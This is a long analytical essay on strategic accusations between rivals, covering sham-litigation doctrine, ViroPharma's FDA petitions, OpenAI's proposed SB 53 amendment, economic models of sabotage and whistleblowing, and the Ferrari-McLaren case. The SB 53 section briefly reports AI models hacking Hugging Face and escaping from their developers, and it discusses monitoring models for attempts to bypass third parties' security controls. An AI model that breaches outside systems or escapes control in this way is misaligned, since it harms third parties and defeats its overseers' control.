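A court considers motive only if the lawsuit meets the first requirement. The studios had reasonable grounds to sue, so the hotel's claim failed regardless of their motive. An AI developer that complains about a rival out of pure self-interest therefore keeps its immunity if it has a plausible case. OpenAI's request that two attorneys general investigate Musk would probably be immune, since OpenAI could point to published reporting.

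Several federal appeals courts apply a looser test to a long series of filings, asking whether the filer cared if they had merit. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, applied that test in *USS-POSCO v. Contra Costa County Building & Construction Trades Council* (1994). It found no sham because the unions accused of abusing the courts had won 15 of their 29 cases.

### How a petition can hold up a generic drug

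A generic is a cheaper copy of a brand-name drug. Its manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the original safety and effectiveness trials but must show that the copy is bioequivalent, which broadly means that it delivers the same active ingredient to the same part of the body at the same rate. The FDA decides what evidence is enough.

Anyone can file a "citizen petition" asking the FDA to take or refrain from an action. Brand-name companies use these petitions to argue that the FDA should demand more evidence from generic manufacturers. The FDA has to answer every petition, and it generally deals with the objections before or on the day it approves the generic. Describing the situation before 2007, one senator complained that filing a petition, however frivolous, "automatically delays the approval of a generic drug". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies,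 includes this quotation in its 2017 *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* against the company Shire ViroPharma.

### ViroPharma's 46 filings

The FTC's allegations never went to trial, but they draw heavily on ViroPharma's own documents. The company, which Shire later bought, had no other drug on the market when it acquired the antibiotic Vancocin in 2004. Vancocin capsules treat a dangerous gut infection and had no patent protection. By 2011, ViroPharma had raised the average wholesale price of the smaller capsule from $6.38 to $24.61. American sales reached almost $300 million a year.

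The main obstacle for generic manufacturers was the FDA's advice that they run expensive trials on patients. In February 2006 the FDA began telling them that a laboratory test of how the capsules dissolved could be enough. ViroPharma filed its first petition the next month. By April 2012 it had made 43 submissions to the FDA, including 24 petition filings, and had brought three lawsuits against it. The FTC called this by far the most filings any company had ever made to the FDA about a single drug. (Many were the same document submitted twice, once as a petition and once as a public comment, so the total exaggerates how much ViroPharma had to say.)

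ViroPharma argued that the capsules might dissolve differently in sick patients, but it never supplied clinical data to support this. Its consultant, who had once run the FDA's bioequivalence division, had warned in 2005 that the argument wouldn't convince anyone without data. One of ViroPharma's internal plans acknowledged that Vancocin itself had won approval in 1986 on the basis of dissolution tests, so the company was demanding testing from its competitors that its own product had never undergone.

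Other documents suggest that ViroPharma understood the value of delay. In a "Generic Management Plan", a consultant recommended petitions and lawsuits before generic approvals to "slow them down". In 2008 another consulting firm told the company that FDA experts had already rejected its arguments, and that its pending petition was "the only thing holding up final approval of a Vancocin generic". A panel of 16 independent experts voted unanimously against ViroPharma's position in August 2009, but the company then made 23 more submissions to the FDA. Just before it expected a competitor to launch in April 2010, it claimed three years of exclusive rights, a move its chief scientific officer called a "Hail Mary pass".

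On 9 April 2012 the FDA rejected ViroPharma's scientific arguments in an 85-page response and approved three generics the same day. The brand lost 70% of its sales within a few months, according to FDLI's *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2020). At the 2011 sales level, each month of delay protected roughly $17 million in sales, enough to pay for many petitions.

In ViroPharma's favour, the FDA published its advice on generic Vancocin for public comment in December 2008 and explained its reasoning in more detail, which the FTC conceded was a success of sorts for the company. It's also unclear how much of the delay ViroPharma caused, since the first of the three generic manufacturers applied in March 2007 and the FDA would have needed some time to review the application anyway. The consultants' reports are good evidence of what ViroPharma believed, but weaker evidence of what the FDA was waiting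 for.

The FTC waited until February 2017 to sue. The trial court rejected ViroPharma's Noerr-Pennington defence at an early stage, according to Dechert's *The Third Circuit Clips the Federal Trade Commission’s Wings*, but dismissed the case because the statute the FTC used lets it sue in federal court only when a company "is violating" or "is about to violate" the law, and ViroPharma's campaign had ended almost five years earlier. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2019 without deciding whether the petitions were a sham, according to Justia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Shire ViroPharma Inc* (2019).

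The FTC could have brought the case before its own administrative judge instead, but that normally leads only to an order to stop (Jones Day, 2019), which is useless against a company that has already finished. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the law the FTC had used against ViroPharma doesn't allow it to recover money. If the FTC was right about what happened, ViroPharma made hundreds of millions of dollars from delay and never had to give any of it to the FTC.

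### The filter Congress added

In September 2007, Congress added section 505(q) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, the FDA can't delay a generic because of a pending petition unless it decides that a delay is necessary to protect public health. The section didn't apply to ViroPharma's original petition or its later additions because the company had first filed in 2006.

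Petitioners also have to sign a certification under penalty of perjury, and the FDA can't consider a petition without one. In it, they must state when they first learned the information they are relying on, name anyone who is paying them to file, and confirm that they have included the unfavourable information they know about. The date makes it harder for a company to hold back an objection for years and raise it just before a competitor launches. The payment disclosure is aimed at proxies, such as a law firm that files without naming its client.

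The FDA must give its final answer within 150 days, down from 180 before 2012. It can also deny a petition at any time, without a full response, if the company's primary purpose was to delay a competitor and the petition raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face. This standard resembles the Supreme Court's two-part test for a sham lawsuit and has the same weakness, because any company that can afford a petition can also pay a scientist to find an issue that looks valid at first sight. The FDA seems to have used this power rarely, if ever.

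### Whether the filter worked

Companies kept filing weak petitions. *Citizen Petitions: Long, Late-Filed, and At-Last Denied* (American University Law Review, 2017), by Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti, examined petitions covered by section 505(q) from 2011 to 2015 and found that the FDA had denied 92% of them. Nearly two in five arrived within six months of the expiration date of a patent or other exclusive right, and the FDA denied almost all of those.

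The denial rate alone doesn't prove bad faith, since most requests to change a regulator's mind probably fail. The timing is more suspicious. A brand-name company knows years in advance when its patents expire, and a real safety problem would be worth raising as soon as the company noticed it. This weakens the possible defense that it has no reason to object to a generic until one is close to approval. Still, the FDA granted about one petition in twelve, so a regulator that ignored every late petition from an interested company would sometimes miss a good point.

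According to the FTC, the FDA told Congress that section 505(q) was "not discouraging the submission of petitions that are intended primarily to delay" competing drugs. The FDA was particularly worried about companies that filed successive petitions on the same drug, because each could require a separate answer. The deadline makes this worse in one respect, because FDA scientists have to work on a weak petition promptly even if they have something more important to do.

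However, the FDA's reports to Congress list very few approvals that it formally postponed because of a petition. This suggests that the new rules reduced the damage a petition can do, although the reports wouldn't show reviews that slowed down while staff dealt with objections. Companies may keep filing because even a small chance of delay is worth more than the cost of a petition, as in the example of the AI developer. In 2019 the FDA published a list of warning signs, such as a long gap between learning something and raising it, and said it would refer suspicious petitions to the FTC, though a referral is a weak threat if the FTC can't make the company pay.

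Ending the automatic delay was probably the most useful change Congress made. The certification makes an abusive petition easier to recognise, but it doesn't require anyone to withdraw an objection because it is late or because a competitor paid for it.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

A company can also raise its rivals' costs by asking for a new rule. Critics suspected OpenAI of doing this when it asked California on 21 August 2026 to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the proposal would require developers to tighten security and to monitor models in training or under evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

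SB 53 as it stands doesn't protect established companies from smaller ones, which Darren Kimura objected such rules could do. Before passing it, legislators raised the revenue threshold for its stricter duties from $100 million to $500 million, which exempts all but the largest developers, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. OpenAI has also repeatedly asked for small companies to be left out. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to Governor Newsom from OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked the state to exempt them from costly requirements. In September 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) said that national safety requirements should apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". Kimura's objection would become much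 stronger if California later lowered the threshold.

The more serious suspicion concerns OpenAI's large competitors. OpenAI had already tightened its own security after its models hacked Hugging Face, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research" (quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez). A law requiring the same measures would therefore add little to OpenAI's costs but could be expensive for a large rival that had not yet adopted them. In Salop and Scheffman's model, a company in OpenAI's position can profit from even a modest burden on its competitors. But much of this burden would be the fixed cost of building monitoring systems, so OpenAI would gain mainly if its rivals had to release their models later.

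The same facts also support a more generous explanation. A developer that pays for a safeguard is at a disadvantage until its competitors pay for it too, and a law is the obvious way to make them. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" A developer that wanted safer AI and one that wanted to slow xAI down could both support OpenAI's amendment. Anthropic and Meta, whose models had escaped too, may have been adding similar controls, in which case the law would cost them little. Nobody seems to have published figures comparing what each company would have to spend.

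Some of the proposal's supporters had no reason to favour OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such hacks 18 days earlier, as the victim of one. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, mocked OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 but welcomed the specific request. He thought it helped that OpenAI was telling legislators a model can be dangerous before it is released.

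OpenAI's request also differs from ViroPharma's petitions because asking for the amendment didn't delay anyone's model, and OpenAI could gain a competitive advantage only if legislators agreed. *Noerr* protects this kind of lobbying most clearly, and legislators could judge the request by asking what the monitoring would prevent and who would pay for it. They had little time, because California's legislative session was about to end. On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four other California bills that had passed the legislature, on subjects such as AI auditors and gene synthesis, but its list did not include an amendment to SB 53.

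A complaint that a rival has broken SB 53 is closer to a drug petition, but the accuser has less to gain from delay. The law doesn't require a developer to postpone a release because someone has complained to the attorney general. A rival that files a baseless complaint can hope to cause the developer bad publicity and perhaps some legal costs, if the attorney general takes an interest. If California required models to be approved before release, as drugs must be, every week that a complaint added to the review could be worth millions of dollars to a competitor, and the state would need something like section 505(q) from the start.

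## Economic models and experiments on false accusation

ViroPharma kept filing petitions because delay was profitable, whether or not the FDA accepted its arguments. Economists have studied a similar incentive in simpler settings than those covered by the theory of raising rivals' costs, often with two contestants and one prize. Their models give conditions under which an accusation is worth making and worth believing. Experiments, mostly on students, have tested a few of these conditions.

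### Lazear's contest

In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), the economist Edward Lazear considered employees competing for a promotion. The employer promotes whoever seems to have produced more. Each employee chooses how much effort to put into their own work and how much to put into spoiling a colleague's, and luck also plays a part. With two contestants, only the lead matters, so taking a point off the other's score is as useful as adding one to your own. Each contestant therefore does more of both until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

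(W₁ − W₂) × g = MCₑ

(W₁ − W₂) × g = MCₛ

W₁ and W₂ are the winner's and loser's prizes, and g is how much one extra point of lead raises the chance of winning. MCₑ and MCₛ are the costs of one more unit of effort and one more unit of sabotage. A bigger gap between the prizes raises the left-hand side of both equations, so it increases both effort and sabotage.

Suppose two AI developers compete for a government contract and the loser gets nothing. Each point of lead in the government's assessment adds one percentage point to a developer's chance of winning, so g is 0.01. Improving its own score by e points costs a developer e²/20, and lowering its rival's by s points costs s²/10, both in millions of dollars. The marginal costs are e/10 and s/5. If the contract is worth $100 million, each developer adds 10 points to its own score and takes 5 off its rival's. If it is worth $200 million, those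 figures double to 20 and 10.

In the larger contest, each developer spends $10 million on harming the other, but the harm cancels out and each still has an even chance of winning. Neither wants to stop alone, because a developer that did would save $10 million but lose ten percentage points of its chance of winning, worth $20 million.

Lazear's remedy was to narrow the pay gap between colleagues who can hurt each other. Nobody sets the prizes in the AI market, though a government could split a contract between developers. Some later theory suggests that splitting the prize would also change who gets attacked. According to *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, a winner-take-all contest can leave strong and weak contestants with similar chances, while several prizes can shift sabotage towards weaker contestants and help the best ones win. *Contests with multiplicative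 sabotage effect* adds that sabotage can be worse between closely matched rivals, a description that fits the leading AI developers.

Lazear's model predicts more accusations when the stakes rise, but it doesn't predict what share of them will be lies, because a true accusation lowers a rival's score just as a false one does.

### Students who misreported each other's work

*Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) tested whether people competing for a bonus would misreport each other's output. In groups of eight, 160 students spent half an hour printing letters and addressing envelopes by hand. Everyone then counted the other students' envelopes and rated the quality of one envelope from each student on a scale from 0 to 1. An experimenter did the same, and a US Postal Service letter carrier later assessed the envelopes independently.

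Some students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others earned the same rate and also competed for a $25 bonus for the highest adjusted output. In one version of the contest, only the experimenter's assessment counted, and in the other, the students' assessments of each other counted too.

| Pay | Envelopes finished | Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | Adjusted output according to other students |
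|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Bonus, students' assessments ignored | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Bonus, students' assessments counted | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When their assessments counted, students undervalued each other's work by about a fifth, and more than half of their counts were wrong. A student who cared only about winning would have reported zero for everyone else, but zeros appeared in just nine of roughly 280 assessments. Most cheating was more modest. A competitor who had finished four more envelopes than the person counting could expect credit for about three of them.

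Students also marked down quality, which is a matter of opinion, so a low mark is easier to excuse. By analogy, a developer is probably more likely to call a rival's tests "inadequate" than to claim that a published report doesn't exist.

Students undervalued each other by almost one envelope even when their assessments had no effect on anyone's pay. That result is only marginally significant, but Carpenter and colleagues think it may be an emotional response to competition. If so, some rivals will believe their own unfair criticism, and a penalty for lying won't discourage them.

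The most surprising result is that students worked less when others could cheat them. The effect on adjusted output disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether each student expected an honest count. A developer that expects competitors to misrepresent its safety reports might similarly put less work into them, or publish less.

### What an accusation tells an observer

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer has broken a particular commitment, and that a rival will accuse it 90% of the time if it has. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the chance of a breach after an accusation:

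P(breach | accusation) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + a × 0.9)

In this example, if the rival accuses 50% of developers that have done nothing wrong, the probability that an accusation is true is about 17%. If it accuses 5% of them, the probability rises to about 67%.

Suppose 10 of 100 developers have broken the commitment, and the rival correctly accuses 9 of them. If it also accuses half of the 90 innocent developers, investigators must look into 54 accusations to find 9 breaches, or six for each breach. If it accuses only 5% of the innocent developers, they need to look into an average of 1.5 accusations per breach. Making the rival better at spotting real breaches hardly helps. Even if it caught all 10, an accusation would raise the chance of a breach to only 18% if it still accused half of the innocent developers.

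Nobody seems to have measured these rates for AI developers, and an observer's guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The example also assumes that the rival's word is the only evidence, but a test report or a log can be convincing whoever supplies it. Still, 17% is higher than 10%, so even a careless rival's accusation may justify an inexpensive check.

A second accuser adds evidence if it has its own information. If two careless rivals reached their conclusions independently, the chance that a breach had occurred would rise to about 26%. If the second only repeated the first's claim, the chance would stay at 17%. For the same reason, the executives who passed on the same rumours about Sam Altman added nothing to the evidence.

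Pei and Strulovici (2019) argue in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* that accusations can be weak evidence even when the accusers have first-hand knowledge. In their model, several people could each become the victim of the same abuser. If the punishment is very heavy, the abuser avoids harming several people at once, so one person's having something to report makes it less likely that the others do. Yet each person is more willing to report if they expect the others to report too. Their decisions then depend more on what they expect from each other than on what they know, and their reports can become almost worthless as evidence. One of the remedies Pei and Strulovici propose is a lighter punishment for the abuser.

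### Penalties that deter liars and silence honest accusers

A company that gains B from a false accusation, and faces a penalty F if someone exposes it, will lose money on average when

p × F > B

where p is the chance of exposure. If a developer stands to gain $3 million and has a 20% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $15 million.

Now consider a watchdog group that is 70% sure a developer skipped a test. It values making the accusation at $1 million. Suppose it faces the same 20% risk of the penalty if it is wrong, and a 5% risk if it is right, because investigators sometimes miss the evidence. Its overall risk is

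0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 9.5%

The watchdog will therefore stay silent if the penalty exceeds about $10.5 million. Any single penalty large enough to deter the lying developer would also silence the watchdog, whose accusation was probably right.

If only accusers who knew their claim was false were punished, the watchdog would risk a penalty only if it were mistaken for a liar. But proving what an accuser knew is harder than proving that it was wrong. If this reduces the chance of catching the lying developer from 20% to 5%, the penalty has to exceed $60 million to deter it. A frontier developer could pay that, but few judges or regulators would impose it for one false complaint.

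### Rewards for insiders

Many American agencies pay people who report wrongdoing. For example, when a tip leads to more than $1 million in penalties, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays the tipster 10% to 30% of the money. Critics, including Britain's financial regulators, have worried that such rewards encourage people to invent accusations. In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017) worked out when rewards would have this effect.

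In their basic model, an employee knows whether her company has broken the law. If she reports it and a court convicts the company, she receives a reward R. If the court acquits, she pays a penalty F. Courts make mistakes, convicting an innocent company with probability x and acquitting a guilty one with probability y. She will report a guilty company but not an innocent one when

x / (1 − x) ≤ F / R < (1 − y) / y

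If the penalty for a false accusation is too small compared with the reward, an insider will accuse innocent companies and hope they are wrongly found guilty. A penalty that is too large will also deter her from reporting guilty companies.

If a court accepts 10% of false reports and rejects 20% of true ones, a $900,000 reward must be paired with a penalty of at least $100,000 but less than $3.6 million to deter false reports without deterring true ones. If the court is wrong 40% of the time in both directions, that range narrows to between $600,000 and $1.35 million. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that greater accuracy is the only change that always helps. Requiring stronger proof discourages true reports as well as false ones, and a country with unreliable courts may do better without rewards.

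Retaliation makes the reward more important. An employee who expects to lose $300,000 in future earnings won't report for a smaller reward, however low the penalty for lying. One combination that works in the model is a reward equal to the penalty plus twice the cost of retaliation. With a $100,000 penalty, this employee's reward would be $700,000.

The American evidence is fairly encouraging. Buccirossi and colleagues cite a study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales of frauds at large companies. Employees exposed 41% of cases in industries where the government paid rewards and 14% elsewhere. Buccirossi and colleagues also say that false reports have not been a major problem for several American programmes. Bigus and Momsen (2023), in *Whistleblowing*, reviewed the wider literature and were more cautious. They agreed that rewards strengthen the incentive to report but warned of unwanted side effects.

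A rival is harder to control than an employee because its reward comes from the market, where no agency can adjust the amount. It may also profit from an accusation that fails. Suppose a conviction would bring it $900,000, as in the example, and the publicity is worth another $200,000 whether or not the court convicts. The minimum penalty rises from $100,000 to about $322,000. For a frontier developer, both gains could be many times larger, and a false accusation might be profitable even if the court were very unlikely to believe it.

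The model also gives a reason not to make employees report inside their company first. If senior managers are responsible for the breach, an internal report warns them, and they can offer the employee a promotion or money to keep quiet. When the reward and the penalty for lying are equal and courts acquit 20% of guilty companies, the reward has to be a third larger than the company's fine to rule out such a deal, so no programme that pays a share of the fine can do it.

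### Reports that nobody can verify

An engineer who says her team skipped a test may have no document to prove it. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies how an official can use such a report when the accused can retaliate. In the model, an employee sees whether her manager misbehaves, and the manager threatens to punish her if the official intervenes.

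If officials intervene only after a report, the manager can infer from an intervention who talked. This lets him target his threat at whoever reports, so the employee stays silent. Officials who follow reports too closely therefore stop receiving them. They do better if they sometimes intervene without a report and sometimes do not act on one.

For example, suppose officials inspect 20% of companies without a report and 60% of those with one. An employee who stays silent then faces a 20% risk of retaliation, and reporting raises it to 60%. If officials inspected every company with a report and no others, reporting would raise her risk from zero to 100%. The threat also becomes more of a burden for the manager, because he has to retaliate against some employees who stayed silent.

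A company with no complaints against it may therefore have frightened its staff into silence. Random inspections also help when the accuser is a rival, because under them a false accusation raises the chance of an inspection by only 40 percentage points. But officials will fail to investigate some true reports and will spend time on companies that did nothing wrong.

Legal protection is the more familiar way to encourage insiders. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested it in a laboratory and found that protected employees reported more misconduct, but that meritless claims gave prosecutors less reason to investigate. Protection therefore deterred less misconduct than intended. This is the same problem as with the 54 accusations, except that here the investigators respond by not pursuing some of them.

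In the theory behind the experiment, unproductive employees may file false claims to delay their dismissal. One solution would be to protect employees only after a court has upheld their claim. Buccirossi and colleagues object that the model assumes an instant verdict and no punishment for lying. Real cases can take years, and an unprotected employee could lose her job before the court ruled in her favor. A rival has no job to protect, but if it sends investigators many weak complaints, they may also give less attention to insiders.

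### Anonymous attacks on companies

Short sellers bet that a company's share price will fall, so they can profit directly from accusing it of something. In *Short and Distort* (2020), Columbia law professor Joshua Mitts examined articles recommending such bets that were published on the investment website Seeking Alpha between 2010 and 2017. He compared articles written under pseudonyms with articles about similar companies written under real names, and limited the main analysis to companies worth at least $2 billion.

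Share prices fell by about 1% more than the market would explain around both kinds of article. About 31% of the fall around pseudonymous articles reversed within a few days. Trading in put options, which gain value when a share price falls, jumped as the pseudonymous articles appeared. Some of this trading took place the day before, when hardly anyone but the author knew an article was coming. Mitts estimated the total mispricing at $20.1 billion across 1,720 pseudonymous articles.

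In one article, an author called SkyTides accused Insulet, which makes insulin pumps, of paying off a whistleblower. The only evidence was that Insulet appeared to have settled a former employee's lawsuit and that a court had sealed parts of his complaint. Insulet's shares fell 7%, from $35.21 to $32.77, and were back above their old price four trading days after the article.

Mitts argues that pseudonyms let authors escape the usual punishment for lying, which is that people stop listening. An author who loses credibility can start again under another name, and investors can't dismiss every new author because some have good reasons to hide their names, such as an employer's rules or the cost of a lawsuit. Consistent with this account, the reversals followed articles by pseudonymous authors who were new or had a good record, and authors with poor records were especially likely to disappear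 once the market stopped reacting to them.

Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, used the study's own data to attack it in *Distorting the Shorts* (Block, 2022). Only 359 of the 1,720 articles (20.9%) included a disclosure that the author was betting against the company, and prices did not bounce back significantly after those. Block attributed nearly all of the reversal to articles published within ten days of a company's earnings announcement, when prices and options trading are volatile anyway. He also calculated that $20.1 billion was just 0.02% of the combined market value involved. Mitts replied that some authors might have lied about their positions.

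Neither man is neutral, since Block earns his living from short selling and Mitts has advised companies that short sellers attacked. One of them, Farmland Partners, hired Mitts as an expert in 2018 after he had told its executives about his research, according to The Japan Times (2022). Block's point about earnings is still serious, because Mitts did not match the articles on how close they were to an earnings announcement. The study is reasonable evidence that somebody traded profitably around these articles, but Mitts could not see who it was. A rebound also does not prove that an author lied. About two-thirds of the average fall remained after five days, so investors apparently thought many of the articles had some merit.

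In *Short and Distort* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Mitts proposed holding websites responsible for tolerating manipulation, since they know which accounts belong to whom. He does not want to ban pseudonyms. A website could keep an author's identity private and still punish the author for repeatedly misleading investors.

### A few developers who meet repeatedly

Unlike the authors Mitts studied, the leading AI developers are few and well known, and they will still be competing next year. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be a careful accuser, which accuses 5% of innocent rivals, or a careless one, which accuses 50%. If investigators show that one of its accusations was false, the chance that it is careful falls to 9%. With the same 10% prior chance of a breach and 90% accuracy as before, its next accusation raises that chance to 18%, compared with 27% without the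 investigators' finding.

Whether this keeps a developer honest depends on how much it values its credibility. Suppose a false accusation brings in $3 million, the chance of exposure is 50%, and credibility is worth $1 million a year. Over ten years (ignoring interest), the expected loss is $5 million, so lying doesn't pay. But some people in the industry expect the race to build the most powerful AI to end much sooner, and a developer that cares only about the next two years expects to lose just $1 million, so lying does pay. It also pays for a developer that plans for ten years but uses a proxy, if that cuts the chance of exposure to 10%. The proxy helps a large company avoid losing credibility over a false accusation, as a new pseudonym did for an author on Seeking Alpha.

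Having several competitors weakens the incentive to sabotage rivals in Lazear's contest. If one of four developers damages another, the remaining two share the benefit without contributing, so each developer would rather someone else made the accusation. This also applies to true accusations, which take money and staff to investigate.

The experiments are only a rough guide to accusations between AI developers. Carpenter's students risked no penalty, and the people they undervalued had no chance to reply. The students could also see the envelopes they were counting, while a developer usually has to guess what happened inside a rival. This makes honest mistakes more likely and deliberate false accusations harder to expose.

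Repeated contact can also produce too few accusations, because fear of retaliation can deter developers from making true accusations as well as false ones. For example, two developers might each know of a real breach by the other. Either would gain $3 million by revealing it, but would lose $5 million when the other retaliated. Both do better by keeping quiet, even without an agreement to do so.

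## Rivals who police shared rules: Formula One and the British drug-marketing code

Competitors who fear retaliation may keep quiet about each other's breaches. Some industries have tried to overcome this by giving them a body to complain to and rules for complaining. The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), which governs Formula One, decides whether a team's car is legal and can punish teams that cheat. In Britain, the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) rules on complaints about how drug companies market their products. The FIA's best-known case of this kind began in 2007 with an accurate tip about Ferrari and ended with a $100 million fine for McLaren, the team that had passed the tip on.

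### The tip about Ferrari's floor

In March 2007, shortly before the season's first race, in Australia, a disaffected Ferrari engineer, Nigel Stepney, contacted McLaren's chief designer, Mike Coughlan, about two parts of the new Ferrari that he thought broke the rules: a device attached to the floor and a separator on the rear wing. Coughlan told his superiors. On 16 March Paddy Lowe, McLaren's engineering director, wrote to Charlie Whiting, who handled technical questions at the FIA.

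In his letter, Lowe asked whether McLaren could fit a mechanism with springs and pivots to the floor of its own car, and he included a drawing. He did not mention Ferrari. The transcript of a later hearing, the FIA's *Extraordinary Meeting of The World Motor Sport Council* (2007), records that he admitted McLaren never intended to fit it. For years, when he suspected a competitor, he had used this kind of letter to keep the request neutral, expecting the answer to be no.

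The FIA agreed with Stepney that the floor device was illegal and tightened its test of how far a floor could flex. It found nothing wrong with the rear wing separator, which he had also reported. Ferrari removed the floor device but kept its victory in Australia because McLaren had decided not to protest against the result.

Lowe's method was useful because the FIA could answer a question about the rules without deciding whether Ferrari had cheated or why McLaren cared, and the answer applied to every team. But the letter also concealed that a Ferrari employee was talking to McLaren. Whiting circulated the letter with his ruling, and McLaren's barrister, Ian Mill, later pointed out that the drawing showed something nobody could have seen from outside the car, so Ferrari could have worked out that it had a leak. Neither Ferrari nor the FIA asked McLaren who had talked.

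### How Ferrari's documents reached McLaren's designer

McLaren's managing director, Jonathan Neale, said he told Coughlan to break off contact with Stepney as soon as they landed from Australia. In April, when Coughlan reported that Stepney was still complaining to him about Ferrari, Neale had a firewall installed to block Stepney's emails. He also agreed to let Coughlan meet Stepney in person to tell him to stop. Coughlan flew to Barcelona on 28 April and came back with about 780 pages of Ferrari's technical documents.

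On 25 May Neale met Coughlan for breakfast to talk about his future at McLaren. Coughlan began to show him some images "in strict confidence". Neale stopped him and told him to destroy anything he shouldn't have, without asking what it was. At the hearing the FIA's president, Max Mosley, suggested that Neale had wanted to turn a blind eye. Neale denied it and said he had been "in firewall mode".

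Ferrari found out by luck. Coughlan's wife took the documents to a copy shop about ten miles from McLaren to have them copied onto discs, and someone at the shop told Ferrari. On 3 July, Ferrari used a High Court order to search the Coughlans' home, found the discs, and wrote to the FIA that night.

### Whether McLaren's source was a whistleblower

The FIA's World Motor Sport Council heard the case in Paris on 26 July, just over three weeks after the search. It had charged McLaren with unauthorised possession of Ferrari's documents under Article 151(c) of its sporting code, which covers fraud and anything that harms a competition or the sport.

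Mill argued that the March tip and the April documents were unrelated. In March, he said, Stepney had reported his employer's breach of the rules, and McLaren was "simply the conduit" to the FIA. In April, in Mill's account, Coughlan had taken the documents for himself, probably because he and Stepney were planning to move to Honda together. Both men met Honda's team in the following weeks. Mill also cited another team, Spyker, which had used a leaked drawing in a protest that season without being charged.

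Mosley answered that a whistleblower is "one who complains to the authority, not to a rival organisation". Mill conceded that Stepney had chosen the wrong route but said he was still a whistleblower. American trade secret law makes the same distinction as Mosley, granting immunity for confidential reports to officials but not to competitors.

Mosley also objected that McLaren needed to tell the FIA only about the parts of the Ferrari that might be illegal, and had every reason to keep quiet about anything legal that it could use. The FIA would therefore have received the same letter whether Stepney had sent McLaren one piece of information or a hundred. Mosley thought this raised "a very strong inference" that there was more, which overstates it, because a letter that fits both possibilities can't show which is true. McLaren's silence was a better argument. Ron Dennis, who ran McLaren, had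 agreed with Ferrari that spring that the teams would raise technical concerns directly with each other, but he never mentioned that a Ferrari employee had been giving McLaren information. Mosley suggested that McLaren had protected Stepney because he was useful.

Dennis replied in a letter of 1 August, which Autosport's *McLaren hit out at Ferrari* reproduces in full. He said he had kept Stepney's name from Ferrari because other employees would stop reporting illegal cars if they expected a competitor to expose them. This is a fair reason for not telling Ferrari, but it doesn't explain why McLaren didn't tell the FIA, which Mosley said would have protected a whistleblower's identity. McLaren could also have told Stepney to contact the FIA himself.

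Dennis complained that as soon as McLaren's agreement with Ferrari took effect, Ferrari sent a "deluge" of questions that were really a "fishing trip" for information about McLaren's car. Ferrari's Jean Todt replied that his team had a doubt about one device and was satisfied with McLaren's answer. Whoever was right, competitors who have to question each other before they complain can use the questions to learn about each other's work.

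### A breach without a penalty

McLaren's main defence in July was that only Coughlan had known about the documents. Investigators had searched 50,000 emails on his laptop. Lowe had traced every improvement to the car and declared "absolute confidence" that none came from Ferrari. McLaren also invited the FIA to send its own technical staff to check. Ferrari claimed that four senior McLaren employees had seen the documents, but its evidence was Coughlan's statement that he had shown two pictures to Neale and one diagram to another engineer.

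The council found that McLaren had broken the code by possessing Ferrari's confidential information. It imposed no penalty because it saw too little evidence that McLaren had used the information, but it reserved the right to reopen the case. The head of the Italian motorsport authority objected in writing that this was "quite difficult to justify", according to Autosport (2007). He had consulted Ferrari before writing, but many people with no connection to Ferrari might have had the same objection.

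Given what the council knew in July, its decision was defensible. Ferrari was competing with McLaren for the championship, so it stood to gain more than anyone from McLaren's punishment. It had also asserted far more than it could prove, though much of what it asserted turned out to be true.

### The drivers' emails

The key evidence came from inside McLaren. On 5 August, during a dispute with Dennis, the driver Fernando Alonso said he had damaging information. Dennis told Mosley, then reported that Alonso had withdrawn the claim. Dennis said he had not believed the claim, and he did not investigate. The FIA later heard a specific allegation that McLaren's drivers had discussed Ferrari's secrets by email. At the end of August, Mosley wrote to three of them, promising not to punish them personally for anything they handed over and warning of serious consequences if they held anything back.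 Alonso and the test driver Pedro de la Rosa produced their emails.

FIA (2007) quoted them at length in its decision of 13 September. On 21 March, three days after the Australian race, de la Rosa asked Coughlan for the weight distribution of "the Red Car" to try in McLaren's simulator. Coughlan sent it by text message. De la Rosa passed the figures to Alonso, to two decimal places, along with the name of a gas that Ferrari used to inflate its tyres. Alonso thought it "very important" to test the gas. De la Rosa assured him that the information was reliable because it came from Stepney, who had also told them when a Ferrari driver would stop for fuel in Australia, though he was wrong by one lap.

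In April, Coughlan also sent de la Rosa a description of Ferrari's braking system and added that McLaren was "looking at something similar". Ferrari confirmed that the description was accurate but incomplete.

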